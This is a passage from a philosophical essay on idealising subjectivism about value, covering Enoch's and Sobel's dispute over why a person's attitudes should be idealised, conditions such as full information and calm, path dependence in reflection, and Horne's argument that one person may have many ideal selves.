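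Enoch thinks the case for idealising a person's attitudes depends on whether the idealised attitudes track what is good for that person or constitute it. If the attitudes of Lonnie-Plus, a calm, informed version of Lonnie, only track what is good for Lonnie, we should make Lonnie-Plus as reliable as we can. If they constitute it, Lonnie-Plus has nothing to be reliable about, and he is no more accurate than an ignorant, angry Lonnie.

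Subjectivists could answer that idealising gives better results, because people often desire things that are plainly bad for them and would do so less often if they were informed. Enoch accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that many theories could yield the same plausible verdicts, so we need some other reason to believe this one.

Lewis suggested that the reason for idealising lies in how people already think. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust a desire more when we know what the thing we desire is like. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly and without ever saying so, that some things are valuable independently of their desires and that imagination helps to detect them. The practice therefore supports the claim that idealised attitudes track value.

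Enoch leaves subjectivists one reply. They can agree that ordinary thought about value rests on a mistaken belief in independent values, and propose to keep as much of it as makes sense without that belief, just as we kept the word "sunrise" after learning that the sun doesn't go round the earth. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute such a revisionary theory. This concession is important because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in this spirit. But revisionists still have to decide which habits of deliberation to keep, since people facing big decisions not only picture the options but also pray, consult their parents and wait until they are calm.

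Enoch also argues that the concerns behind subjectivism favour *actual* attitudes. Railton wants a person's good to engage her, and Williams wants her reasons to be able to explain what she does. Both concerns are about the person as she is. Enoch therefore thinks idealisers start from actual attitudes and then patch the theory wherever it gives the wrong answer.

Sobel finds this unconvincing. If reasons had to move people as they actually are, nobody could fail to act on a reason, and Williams wanted to allow for such failures. A person's actual desires are also not always the ones that suit him best. An addict may find his own craving alien, whereas few people feel alienated by learning that they would love butter pecan ice cream if they tried it. It would be very strange for someone to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because their answers might give her new desires.

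### The ice-cream test

Sobel also offers a positive reason to idealise. Suppose some experts want to find out which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. They might ask her to cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste affects the first spoonful. They might also run the test double-blind, so that nobody can steer the result toward a particular flavour. These precautions give her a more accurate impression of each flavour, and none requires the experts to assume that she ought to prefer a particular one.

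According to Sobel, information helps the procedure in a subjective theory of well-being get an independent fact right, much as a watch must get the time right. Here the fact is what an option would be like, not how good it is. Suppose Nora wants a job in a workshop that she imagines as peaceful, when it is actually deafening. She does want the job, but her desire doesn't respond to what the job is really like. Sobel thinks that a desire which would survive an accurate picture of its object is more genuinely a desire *for* that object. Subjectivists can therefore give such desires special authority without first deciding which objects are good.

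He adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. This is a fair defence of full information as an idealising condition, but it wouldn't help someone who also made it a condition that Caligula be kind.

Perhaps the ice-cream test works only because the taster already wants something she will enjoy, and the test just shows her how to get it. Sobel discusses a theory by Donald Hubin that fits this suspicion. It counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake, and uses information to find out how she can get it. If she is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. But Enoch can't use this theory against Sobel, because he thinks Hubin must also justify counting some actual desires and ignoring others.

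Sobel's argument seems to me a good answer to Enoch where information is concerned, though Enoch rejects it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The watch example assumes that the only independent facts worth getting right are facts about value, and subjectivists can deny that. Similarly, many philosophers think an object is red because of how it looks to people, but they still specify normal eyesight and daylight. They can reject what someone sees through green sunglasses without believing that redness is independent of how things look.

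The dispute continues. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) answers critics of his book on reasons and explains why he prefers idealised desires to actual ones. One critic argues that a simpler form of subjectivism would solve the problem that led him to idealise.

Sobel acknowledges that this rationale doesn't apply to an idealisation that can't be relied on to forecast accurately. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be. He thinks subjectivism does require us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. It matters here whether an idealisation gives a person a better view of the options or changes the person. Cleansing the taster's palate improves her view, but training her to prefer subtle flavours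 would change her, and the experts would need some other justification for doing that.

### The conditions one by one

For each of the usual conditions, we can ask whether we could state it without evaluative terms and whether the need for an accurate picture would justify it.

| Condition | Statable in non-evaluative terms? | Justified by accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Yes, if it leaves out facts about value | Mostly |
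| Relevant information | Yes, but the neutral versions include too much | Partly |
| Vivid imagination | Yes | Yes, but accuracy doesn't settle whose experience to imagine |
| Calm | Yes | Only when the emotion has nothing to do with the option |
| Freedom from bias | Only for beliefs about facts | Only for beliefs about facts |
| Coherence | Yes for consistency, less clearly for "fit" | No |
| Empathy | Yes | Knowing what others feel, but not caring about it |
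| Benevolence | Only with a neutral definition of welfare | No |

Firth showed how to state the full-information condition neutrally, by leaving moral facts out of what the observer knows. The aim of accuracy justifies most of this condition, but not all of it. For example, if Lonnie is choosing a beach, knowing how many grains of sand are on it will add nothing to his picture of the holiday. Sobel notes that Williams requires only that there be no false beliefs, and Lewis only that imagination be accurate.

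Another argument for including every fact is that, if there are no independent values, someone who knows all the facts has nothing left to learn, so she has no reason to put off a decision in case she discovers something new. But this shows only that she can stop looking. If she can't work out from her present knowledge what to want for its own sake, it isn't clear why she could with more knowledge of the same kind.

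Some people don't want to know certain facts. For example, a widower may prefer never to learn whether his wife was faithful. An advisor can respect that wish by learning the answer and recommending that the widower not find out. A harder case is someone who cares so little about truth that she would alter her own mind, if she could, to keep her comforting beliefs forever. Informing her idealised self goes against her own policy, and we can't justify doing so just by saying that she ought to care more about the truth.

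**Relevant information.** To exclude facts about grains of sand, an author could require only relevant facts, and define a fact as relevant if learning it would change the person's attitude. This definition is neutral, but suppose Nora would stop liking a restaurant if she learned that its cook has the same first name as her dentist. That fact is then relevant, and requiring facts to be about the option wouldn't exclude it, because it is about the restaurant. The natural objection, that the name *shouldn't* matter to her, is an evaluative claim.

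**Vivid imagination.** Sobel's argument supports requiring vivid imagination, but only up to the intensity of the real experience, since a more intense image would be inaccurate. The difficulty arises when a choice affects several people. Suppose Nora could spend €10,000 on a grand piano or give it to a charity that would use it to save several lives. She is inclined to buy the piano, but would give the money away if she vividly imagined what those lives mean to the people who would otherwise lose them.

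She could also vividly imagine playing the piano every evening for thirty years. If she gives each *option* the same attention, the piano gets as much as all the lives together. If she gives each *person* the same attention, the procedure has made her impartial before she has decided anything. Sobel can avoid this question in a theory of well-being, where only Nora's own life is at issue, but anyone giving a theory of everything she values has to face it.

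One idealising condition is calm. A man whose hand is trapped under a boulder will die unless he cuts it off. He is too frightened to do it, but in a calmer state he would want himself to. If fear stops him from picturing life with one hand, then calm gives him a more accurate picture. Calm can also remove feelings that have nothing to do with the options, such as the homesickness that may make every destination look bleak to Lonnie.

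But fear of cutting off one's hand is a response to what the act would be like, not a feeling left over from something else, and anger at an injustice is likewise a response to the injustice. Requiring complete calm would remove both feelings, and the person might then understand the facts equally well but care about them less. Most people trust the decisions they make when calm more than those they make when angry or afraid. That is evidence of what they value in a decision, and someone who values passion more could reasonably ask why her calm judgments should have authority over her.

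One possible idealising condition is freedom from bias. We can use accident statistics to show that someone overestimates the risk of flying. But we have no such record of how much more a mother should care about her own daughter than about other children, so to call her preference a bias, we would need to know how much partiality is right.

A more neutral test would discount any influence that would have worked whatever view it was used to promote. If an orator could have persuaded Nora of anything, the test gives little weight to the view he did persuade her of. But the test also discounts her love for her family and home town, since she would have loved different ones if she had grown up elsewhere.

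Some apparent biases don't need a separate idealising condition. Suppose Nora campaigns passionately for a cause, then discovers that she took it up mainly to impress a friend. If the discovery ends her enthusiasm, a condition requiring her to be informed is enough to remove the bias. If she carries on, anyone who still calls her enthusiasm a bias is relying on a view about which motives are respectable.

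Logicians can define consistency exactly, but accuracy doesn't justify requiring people's preferences to be consistent. However well Lonnie knows his three destinations, he can still prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The booking fees give him a reason to change these preferences only if he minds paying them, and he would have to weigh the fees against the preference he must give up.

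A better argument is that a circular ranking gives no answer when he can choose among all three places, so a procedure for determining what he values has to remove the circle. This supports requiring a minimum of consistency, but not the preference for simple principles that models of reflective equilibrium rely on so heavily. One could borrow that preference from physics, where simple theories have often turned out to be true. But if there are no independent values, a moral principle's simplicity can't be evidence that it matches them, and Enoch's objection applies in full.

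**Empathy.** Sobel's argument covers knowing how other people feel, since this is part of knowing what an option would be like, but it doesn't cover being moved by what they feel. Caligula, for example, would need to understand his victims' suffering well to enjoy it.

To be benevolent is to care about welfare, so anyone who uses benevolence as an idealising condition must first define welfare. An accurate picture of the options does not guarantee that a person will care about welfare, so those who require benevolence have to defend it in some other way.

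### A benevolent observer

Firth considered giving his ideal observer love and compassion. He didn't think this would be a logical mistake, but he doubted that these virtues make anyone a better moral judge. He thought that whatever they contribute to good judgement comes from knowledge and disinterestedness, which his observer already has.

Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, takes the opposite course. (This is Michael Campbell, not the author of *Phenomenal Well-Being*.) He holds that something is morally valuable if and only if, and because, it elicits a suitable attitude from an observer with four traits:

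- being *properly informed*, or knowing all the relevant facts;
- being *rational*, both in reasoning about means and in the formal sense;
- being *benevolent*, or caring impartially, and for its own sake, about the welfare of conscious creatures;
- being *minimal*, or having the least complex psychology that allows the other three traits.

The definition isn't obviously circular, because it explains moral value in terms of welfare, and it may be possible to explain welfare without mentioning morality. Shemmer's charge of circularity would apply again if the theory were about welfare itself. Benevolence may also help with the problem of relevance, since the relevant facts could be those that affect someone's welfare.

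Still, the description of the observer settles most of what is valuable. The observer cares about welfare, and the minimality requirement removes any other concern that the remaining traits don't need. Campbell concludes that only welfare has essential moral value, and arrives at an unusual form of utilitarianism. He also accepts what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

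A reader who already rejects utilitarianism will probably reject this observer too. But Campbell argues that we should revise our moral concepts to serve the aims of moral theory, which is roughly the course Enoch leaves open. He doesn't claim to analyse what people ordinarily mean by moral words. His theory is also easier to argue with than one that relies on a word such as "unbiased", because Victor can identify "impartially" as the condition he rejects. If he agreed to become unbiased, he might discover only later that the author meant this to remove his attachment to his compatriots.

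### A novel that turns its readers into egoists

Accurate information is the easiest condition to defend, but it leaves many details of the procedure open. Something has to settle them, and there seem to be three possibilities: a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, the person's actual attitudes, or her idealised ones.

This problem would not arise for a robot whose programmers had stored its only goal, making paperclips, in a separate file. They could make the robot more knowledgeable and then check that the file hadn't changed. They could also read the file to learn what the robot valued, without needing an idealisation procedure. People don't seem to contain such a file, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone couldn't reveal its contents even if they did. An author therefore can't simply require the procedure to leave Nora's values as they are,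 because its outcome is supposed to determine what they are. Some other restriction is needed to rule out procedures such as a blow to the head that made her love eating bricks.

A less violent example is harder to dismiss. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Nora is an altruist, and she knows that reading it would make her an egoist. Should her idealisation procedure include reading the novel?

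It is hard to choose idealising conditions without relying on somebody's attitudes. Nora regards a novel about an egoist's life as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would say it had shown her a better way to live. Full information may not require that she read it, since her idealised self could know every word of the book and its effect on readers without being affected in the same way. Sobel's test depends on whether the novel would give her a more accurate picture of an egoist's life. It might, but the beauty of its prose might also change her. Even if she could separate these effects, someone would have to decide which other books she should read, and whether an equally good novel about a generous life should come before or after this one. If the order affects what she ends up valuing, we need a rule for choosing it, and we can't get that rule from facts about the books.

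A machine that produces intense bliss would raise the same difficulty. Suppose its users come to think of this bliss as the highest good, through a stronger version of the process by which people come to love travel or good food. As with heroin and parenthood, a complete description of their brains might not show whether they had gained an insight or become addicted.

Nora's actual attitudes do provide an answer. She distrusts the novel, so her procedure leaves it out. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, because nobody else's standard decides the matter. But Nora may also believe that she shouldn't avoid a book merely because she dislikes where it would lead her. Telling her to use whichever procedure she prefers would then be circular, because she would already need a procedure to decide between these attitudes.

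Even if she had no such doubts, it would be unclear why her attitudes about procedures should overrule her other attitudes. Suppose her preferred way of reflecting led her to give up her closest friendship. She could accept the result or conclude that her way of reflecting was flawed. People do reason in the second way, but a theory that treats their present views about procedures as final doesn't allow it.

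It also makes those views immune to error. A member of a cult may sincerely want to settle his values by reading only the leader's speeches. He thinks he is already using the right procedure, and he will never find out what he has missed. As Sobel describes it, one of Rosati's proposals relies on what a person would want in circumstances that she accepts as authoritative when sober and aware. This excludes procedures that appeal to someone only when he is drunk, but the cult member may be sober. If we also require him to be aware of what lies outside the cult, we have begun to idealise his attitudes about idealisation.

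The last possibility is to use the procedure that Nora would choose with **idealised attitudes**. Taken literally, this is circular, because we need a procedure to idealise the attitudes with which she chooses one. We could try to break the circle by accepting any procedure that Nora would endorse after undergoing it, but it is very easy for a procedure to pass this test.

### Why self-approval proves little

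Call a procedure *I* self-approving for Nora if *I*(Nora), the person who comes out of it, wants *I* to determine what is valuable for the original Nora. Suppose *I* is taking a pill that makes her care only about paperclips. This procedure is self-approving, because the new Nora will see that letting it determine the original Nora's values means more effort goes into making paperclips.

The same argument works for goals other than making paperclips. Whatever goal *X* a procedure gives Nora, she will then have a reason to endorse the procedure, because it led her to pursue *X*. Reading the novel and leaving it unread both pass the test, since Nora the egoist is glad she read it and Nora the altruist is glad she didn't. So two procedures that lead to opposite values can both pass, and the values that pass may have almost no connection with what Nora cares about now.

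Failing the test is a little more informative. Someone might come out of a procedure and warn us that it had worn her down until she agreed with whatever she last heard. We would have some reason to believe her, though not a decisive one, because a procedure could also make a person too suspicious of herself. Requiring approval from people who had gone through other procedures would make the test harder to pass, but somebody would have to choose those procedures.

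Adding more checks doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose ten copies of Nora think about her values for a thousand years, and before they take any step in reasoning, ten more copies spend a thousand years examining it. One can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, and who examines the second group's reasoning. Any stopping point looks arbitrary if the copies' conclusion is supposed to constitute what is valuable for Nora. If it were only an estimate of what is valuable for her, it would just have to be good enough, as with Lonnie's parliament of possible selves.

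### Doing without a neutral procedure

A subjectivist could accept that some conditions presuppose values, state those assumptions openly and keep them modest. Some assumptions determine much more of the result than others. Nearly everyone, including Victor, would rather base their choices on accurate beliefs than false ones, and many would agree to wait until a bad mood had passed. Far fewer would agree in advance to care equally about everybody. The double-blind version of the ice-cream test suggests a rough standard, which is to prefer conditions that people with different values would accept before they knew which side the results would favour. This approach gives up strict neutrality, and the cult member might reject even these conditions. But it makes the theory much harder to rig and lets critics see what it assumes.

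Another response is to treat the idealised standard as provisional. A similar standard for mathematics would say that we should believe about mathematics whatever an idealised version of us would believe. This isn't a very attractive account of what makes theorems true, but it might have been a sensible rule for people who were still deeply confused about mathematics to follow until they understood the subject better. We may be similarly confused about values.

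The rule has some appeal whichever view of value is correct. If values are independent of us and good reflection leads to them, we will find them by following the rule. If reflection sometimes misses them, it may still be the best method we have. And if idealised attitudes constitute value, the rule is correct. We still have to choose which kind of reflection to use, but this problem is less serious if we treat the choice as provisional, because we can correct it later. Nora could begin with the information that she and most other people would trust, and put off reading the novel. She could always read it later, but once she had read it she might not want to return to altruism.

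How far a person should defer to an idealising procedure depends partly on how settled her values are. If she has hardly any views about what matters, she risks little by accepting whatever conclusions she would reach on reflection. If she has firm convictions, a poorly understood procedure might lead her to give up something she thinks worth fighting for, so she might prefer a cautious procedure that fills gaps in her outlook without replacing it.

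A more radical response is that valuing is partly a choice. Suppose Nora should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. If she asks what she should do, the theory's answer is whatever she would do in the situation she is already in. This doesn't help her, because her decision is supposed to settle the matter. However good her information is, at some point she has to commit to something without a standard that already contains the answer.

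On this view, which has something in common with existentialism, Nora's hypothetical selves are advisors, and she decides how far to trust them. She might listen carefully to a version of herself that had seen more of the world, and give much less weight to one with an enlarged brain whose concerns she couldn't understand. If she learned that she would become a monster under conditions she had always considered ideal, she wouldn't have to accept the monster's values as her own. She could treat this as one more fact about herself and reject both the monster and the parts of her that would lead to it. She could still make mistakes about means, so this view doesn't change the case of Lonnie and the milk.

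This gives Nora more control over her own values than the other responses do, but it makes it harder to say how she could be wrong about them. If no standard governs her choice, it may seem no better than picking one of two identical tins from a shelf. Defenders can answer that, unlike with the tins, she isn't indifferent between the options, and that her choice grows out of things she already cares about. That seems right as a description of how people choose. But one of the main reasons to look beyond present attitudes was that they could be wrong, and on this view Nora can be wrong only relative to commitments she has already made. The view also doesn't help someone who has to act on Nora's behalf when she hasn't chosen.

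Enoch accepts values independent of anyone's attitudes, and he has a separate argument for them based on how people should handle disagreement. If Lonnie wants to swim and Tad wants to visit a museum, neither should insist on his choice just because he prefers it, and they might take turns or toss a coin. But if they disagree about which bus goes to the hospital, Lonnie may stand firm if he has good grounds for his view. Enoch thinks moral disagreements are more like the one about the bus. Nobody supposes that Victor's critics should toss a coin with him over whether to rescue a drowning foreigner. Subjectivists can reply that people may stand firm on moral preferences, but they need an independent reason for this exception. Enoch says the argument goes a fair way toward establishing independent values, though not all the way.

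If there are such values, we have the same reason to improve our reflection as to repair a watch. Enoch can therefore explain why anyone should idealise, which he thinks most subjectivists can't. But we can check a watch against other clocks, and we have no separate way to detect values. To find out whether calm people detect them better than angry people do, we would have to compare their judgements with some we already believed to be correct. So Enoch still can't show which changes are improvements without assuming that at least some judgements about value are true.

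## Whether idealisation yields one set of values

Suppose Nora has settled on idealising conditions that most people would accept, such as accurate information and a calm mood, and has put off reading the novel. The procedure could still produce different results. If idealised attitudes constitute value, no independent fact makes one of these results correct, so an idealising subjectivist has to say what is valuable for Nora when two equally good versions of her disagree.

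### Three ways to get more than one answer

A procedure can fail to give a unique result for three different reasons:

| What stays the same | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person and the procedure | The order of learning | Nora hears the case against dairy farming before or after a happy year on her uncle's farm |
| The person | The procedure | Nora reflects for years in a place where nobody needs help, or while working in a famine |
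| The procedure | The person | Nora and Victor both learn all the facts |

In the second example, Nora wouldn't be misinformed in either setting. But with nothing urgent to do, she might come to care most about planning a good distant future, while in the famine she might build her life around relieving present suffering. It isn't obvious which setting is better for working out what she values.

The result of idealisation could vary with the procedure, the person or the order in which arguments are heard, and an argument for one kind of variation doesn't establish the others. One procedure might always keep the commitments Nora is surest of, and another might always favour the simplest principles. Each could give her the same result whatever order she heard the arguments in, even if the two results differed. Nora and Victor might also each have a single stable outlook, however they reflected,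 and disagree forever. Similarly, in Freivogel's simulations, a person who could reach a full equilibrium could usually reach only one, but two people usually reached different ones. Two people with identical starting attitudes might part ways only because they heard the same arguments in different orders, in which case each could have ended up where the other did.

Which kind of divergence is a problem depends on the theory. Idealising subjectivism makes value relative to a person, so it can accept one answer for Nora and another for Victor. Firth's ideal observer theory and the view Smith held in 1994 can't accept this, because both need everyone's idealised attitudes to agree. Even a subjectivist has a problem if Nora's own result depends on the order in which she learns things or on which procedure is used.

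### A rule that makes order matter

Path dependence means that the outcome of reflection depends on the order in which information, arguments or experiences arrive. A very simple rule is enough to produce it. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who was torn between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose the student considers two commitments:

- *M*: I ought to stay with my mother.
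- *F*: I ought to leave and fight.

He knows he can't do both. He considers commitments one at a time, accepts a new one only if it fits those he already holds, and never drops one he has accepted.

He accepts whichever of *M* and *F* he considers first, then rejects the other. He ends up with the same information either way, and both endpoints are stable because going through the commitments again would change nothing. With ten unrelated conflicts like this one, he would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible endpoints.

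This rule is too rigid, since he can never revise an earlier choice. Suppose instead that he accepts a new commitment whenever he is surer of it than of everything it conflicts with, drops whatever it conflicts with, and keeps reconsidering commitments he has rejected. If commitments conflict only in pairs, and his confidence in each stays fixed with no ties, the order in which he considers them no longer matters. He eventually accepts the commitment he is surest of and never drops it, which permanently rules out anything that conflicts with it. The same reasoning then applies to the surest of the remaining commitments, and so on.

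Conflicting commitments therefore don't make path dependence inevitable, but the conditions that prevent it here are demanding. Sartre's student is torn because he is about equally sure of *M* and *F*. His confidence probably wouldn't stay fixed either, since a year of looking after his mother could make him surer of *M*, and a year among soldiers could make him surer of *F*. Ordinary experiences often change people's commitments in this way. Someone falls in love, moves across the country with his partner, and within a few years has friends and political views that he would never have had otherwise.

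We could try to remove the effect of order by choosing the endpoint that most possible orders lead to, but the result would then depend on how we count commitments. Under the rigid rule, half the orders lead to *M* and half to *F*. If we instead write *F* as three commitments (to defend the country, to resist the occupation and to do one's share of the fighting), each of which conflicts with *M*, the student keeps *M* only if he considers it before all three, which happens in a quarter of the orders. If these are just three ways of wording the same commitment, his values haven't changed, so the method needs a rule for counting commitments.

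Giving the student all the information at once wouldn't settle the matter either. He would still have to choose between *M* and *F*, and there may be several ways to turn him into someone who knows everything.

### Too many ideal selves

In *Too many cooks* (*Synthese*, 2022), Horne argues that a person's actual outlook doesn't determine a single idealised one. Horne is responding to Joshua Gert, who thinks that objective values often leave us free to choose because they are hard to compare. Gert thinks desires are more likely to differ in strength along one scale, and so to favour one option.

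Horne thinks idealisation undermines this contrast, because information adds options as well as removing them. A person who learns that the glass of gin he wants contains petrol loses an option, but there are countless things, from kiwi fruit to Morris dancing, that he would want if he knew what they were like.

Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a marine biologist, a conservationist, a climate scientist or an investment banker who funds green technology. She might also do well as an eco-terrorist, if she found the planning absorbing and loved her comrades. Someone who believes in objective values can exclude that life because it involves harming people, but a subjectivist can exclude it only if it conflicts with something Greenie cares about.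 Horne therefore concludes that subjectivists face more indeterminacy than their opponents.

The argument then presents a dilemma. If a single ideal self can appreciate all of these lives and finds them equally attractive, she can't tell Greenie which to choose. Or perhaps nobody can combine such different outlooks, as Rosati suspected, in which case Greenie has many ideal selves. The terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist would find the terrorist horrifying. Horne calls their conceptions of Greenie's good incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure for comparison.

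An author could try to break the deadlock by favouring the most elegant or coherent ideal self. Horne replies that if elegance is part of what makes a self ideal, all the ideal selves already have it, and if it isn't, the author has brought in a value from outside.

Another suggestion is to favour the ideal self most similar to the actual Greenie. Horne objects that we could measure similarity by how many desires survive, or by their strength or duration, and that several selves may be equally similar to her anyway. It is also unclear why resembling someone's present outlook should count in an ideal self's favour, given that we idealise people because their present outlooks contain mistakes.

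These objections seem good against the claim that similarity picks out exactly one ideal self, but similarity could still rule out a great many. Horne counts an ideal self for every consistent set of desires a person could start from, including sets with only one desire. Suppose Greenie has ten desires, and the only conflict is between two of them. She then has 767 consistent starting sets. If the procedure may drop a desire only when it conflicts with one she keeps, just two sets remain. This rule assumes only that a procedure shouldn't discard a desire for no reason, not that Greenie's present outlook is reliable. Horne might answer that Greenie could reasonably sacrifice one desire to satisfy others much better, which would make some of the excluded sets permissible again.

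Greenie is also only a sketch. A real person with her concerns might have a brother who works at a power station, hate violence and cope badly with living in hiding. These facts wouldn't guarantee a single ideal self, but they would count against some of the lives on Horne's list.

### Choosing which ideal self to trust

Horne considers holding a vote among the ideal selves, much like the parliament of Lonnie's possible selves. Some voting rule could probably deal with the ties, and Horne suspects the winners would tend to be moderate. The main objection is that Greenie could hardly ever work out the result. Even if she could, she might not care about it, since the selves who voted for the winning option might have had incompatible reasons.

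Horne prefers a solution modelled on trusteeship. On this view, Greenie should do what one particular ideal self would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she could look over them all. That self resembles a trustee, who uses her own judgement about Greenie's interests, rather than a delegate, who only carries out Greenie's present wishes.

Horne argues that the actual Greenie should make this choice, even though she is ignorant and confused. Horne's reason is that idealising was meant to remove ignorance and confusion, and every self Greenie is choosing among is already free of them, so the choice is simply up to her.

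She also can't excuse every change of mind by saying that some ideal self would have approved. Suppose she commits herself to marine biology and then starts acting like the eco-terrorist she could have chosen to be. She is now a different person to idealise, because of her commitment and what she has invested in it. Her new conduct is rational only if an ideal self that takes these facts into account supports it.

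The proposal does fairly well on authority, since Greenie has chosen her own advisor, but it less clearly provides determinacy. Horne acknowledges that it works only if the actual person would respond to her ideal selves in a determinate way, a psychological assumption that could easily be false. Greenie might choose the first ideal self who impresses her, so her choice would depend on the order in which she met them. She would also have to compare a huge number of lives, which Sobel thought too much even for a fully informed advisor.

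### Reasons to expect agreement

This problem would be much less serious if reflection brought people's values together, including those of different versions of the same person. Parfit thought it would bring different people's moral views together. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claims that people would have similar normative beliefs if they all

- knew the relevant non-normative facts;
- used the same normative concepts;
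- understood and carefully considered the relevant arguments;
- were free from distorting influences.

Parfit believed that we can recognise some truths about reasons, and he thought this view would be hard to defend if people still disagreed deeply under idealised conditions.

In support, he argued that the best versions of three rival traditions (Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism) agree about which acts are wrong. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. Critics reply that these defenders would still disagree about why those acts are wrong. In a similar situation in science, where incompatible theories explain the same evidence equally well, philosophers have traditionally used this fact to argue against realism.

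If every acceptable theory told Nora to keep a promise, she would know what to do even if the theories disagreed about why, so an idealisation procedure might not need them to agree on explanations. But theories that agree about familiar cases can disagree about new ones. People who act the same way can also value different things. Someone who keeps promises to preserve trust values something different from someone who thinks that promises bind even when nobody would find out they were broken.

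If the only evidence that an influence distorted someone's thinking is that he reached the wrong conclusion, then Parfit's claim that people free of distorting influences would agree is true by definition. Smith had the same difficulty when he blamed disagreement on groupthink and arrogance.

There are also more ordinary reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes that look like conflicts of value depend on facts. A man who supports long prison sentences only because he thinks they deter crime would change his mind if he learned that they didn't. Nearly everyone also shares many needs, such as food, health and company, and most plans are easier to carry out in peace than in war.

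However, even if human nature gives people similar needs and makes similar things good for them, they might still disagree about whose good should come first. Lonnie and Tad both need water when they are ill, but each wants the last bottle for himself.

People may also agree on a general aim but interpret it differently. Two athletes who both want to be as fit as possible could learn everything about physiology and still choose different training, one for marathons and the other for sprints. Neither has to be wrong about what fitness is. Similarly, two people who want to do as much good as possible could disagree about whether that means creating more happy people or helping those who already exist.

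### Why information might not be enough

Street's Caligula is one of many coherent agents with strange ends. Others might want above all to eat bricks or fill the universe with helium. If such agents are possible, knowledge and coherence don't guarantee convergence. That is a serious problem for a theory that requires every possible rational being to agree. It is much weaker evidence against convergence among human beings, who might agree because of what they have in common. Similarly, most people like sweet food, even if a creature that hates it is possible.

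The argument that facts don't settle conflicts between ends applies to ordinary people as well. Suppose Nora cares about making music and about helping strangers. She gives music a weight of *w* and help a weight of 1 − *w*. A year in an orchestra would score 10 for music and 0 for help, while a year at a clinic would score 0 for music and 4 for help. She would prefer the orchestra if

10*w* > 4(1 − *w*),

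which is true when *w* is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29. Better information could correct the 10 and the 4, but no fact about orchestras or clinics implies a value for *w*. If Nora's weight is 0.4 and her friend's is 0.2, they could agree about all the facts and still choose differently.

Learning could change Nora's weights. After meeting the patients, she might care less about the orchestra. But the facts would cause this change without logically requiring it, and her friend might meet the same patients and react differently. Whether people's weights tend to converge as they learn is partly an empirical question.

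Some philosophers think that rationality restricts people's ends more than followers of Hume usually admit. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, notes that orthodox Humeans deny that any rational principle governs the content of desires, yet reject desires with misinformed content. Jian argues that rejecting these desires requires a principle about feasibility that partly restricts what people can rationally desire. Even if this is right, the principle doesn't determine whether Nora should prefer a year in the orchestra or a year at the clinic, because both are feasible.

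It also matters whether we expect people's judgements or their motives to converge. Victor might come to judge that foreigners matter as much as his compatriots and still want to help his compatriots first. Whether his idealised values had then converged with Nora's would depend on whether the procedure counts judgements or desires. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, discusses whether widespread agreement could lead humanity to a nearly ideal future. This would require people both to converge on the right moral view and to be motivated to promote what is good overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a more likely route is for some people to converge and then compromise or trade with others.

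### What disagreeing selves can still settle

Complete agreement may not be necessary. Suppose Greenie has three ideal selves, who rank marine biology (*A*), conservation (*B*), investment banking (*C*) and sabotaging power stations (*D*) as follows:

- The first ranks them *A* > *B* > *C* > *D*.
- The second ranks them *B* > *A* > *C* > *D*.
- The third ranks them *A* > *C* > *B* > *D*.

We can count one career as better for Greenie than another only if all three selves prefer it. There are six pairs to compare:

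| Pair | First self | Second self | Third self | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | *A* | *B* | *A* | Open |
| *A* and *C* | *A* | *A* | *A* | *A* is better |
| *A* and *D* | *A* | *A* | *A* | *A* is better |
| *B* and *C* | *B* | *B* | *C* | Open |
| *B* and *D* | *B* | *B* | *B* | *B* is better |
| *C* and *D* | *C* | *C* | *C* | *C* is better |

The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs but not all. The three selves agree on four of the six pairs. If they ranked the careers at random, all three would agree about any given pair only a quarter of the time, so we would expect them to agree on one or two pairs.

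Whether this ranking is enough to guide Greenie depends on which careers are open to her. It rules out sabotaging power stations if she has any other option, and banking if she could be a marine biologist. If all four careers are available, that leaves marine biology and conservation. If she can't get a place to study marine biology, the ranking doesn't help her choose between conservation and banking.

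An open pair differs from a tie. If marine biology and conservation were exactly equally good for Greenie, a small pay rise for marine biologists would make marine biology better. With an open pair, the second self might still prefer conservation after the rise, and the pair would then stay open.

Greenie could also do badly by switching freely between options in open pairs. She could move from marine biology to conservation, and later from conservation to banking, and neither move would go against the ranking. But all three selves consider banking worse than marine biology, where she started. She can avoid this by remembering which options she has given up and refusing any new option that is worse than one of them.

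Majority rule would fill the gaps. Two of the three selves prefer *A* to *B*, and two prefer *B* to *C*, so the result is *A* > *B* > *C* > *D*. But if two more selves shared the second one's ranking, *B* would beat *A* by three votes to two. The number of votes an outlook should have is hard to determine, because countless slightly different versions of Greenie may share it. Requiring unanimity avoids this problem, because adding selves whose rankings are already represented doesn't change the result.

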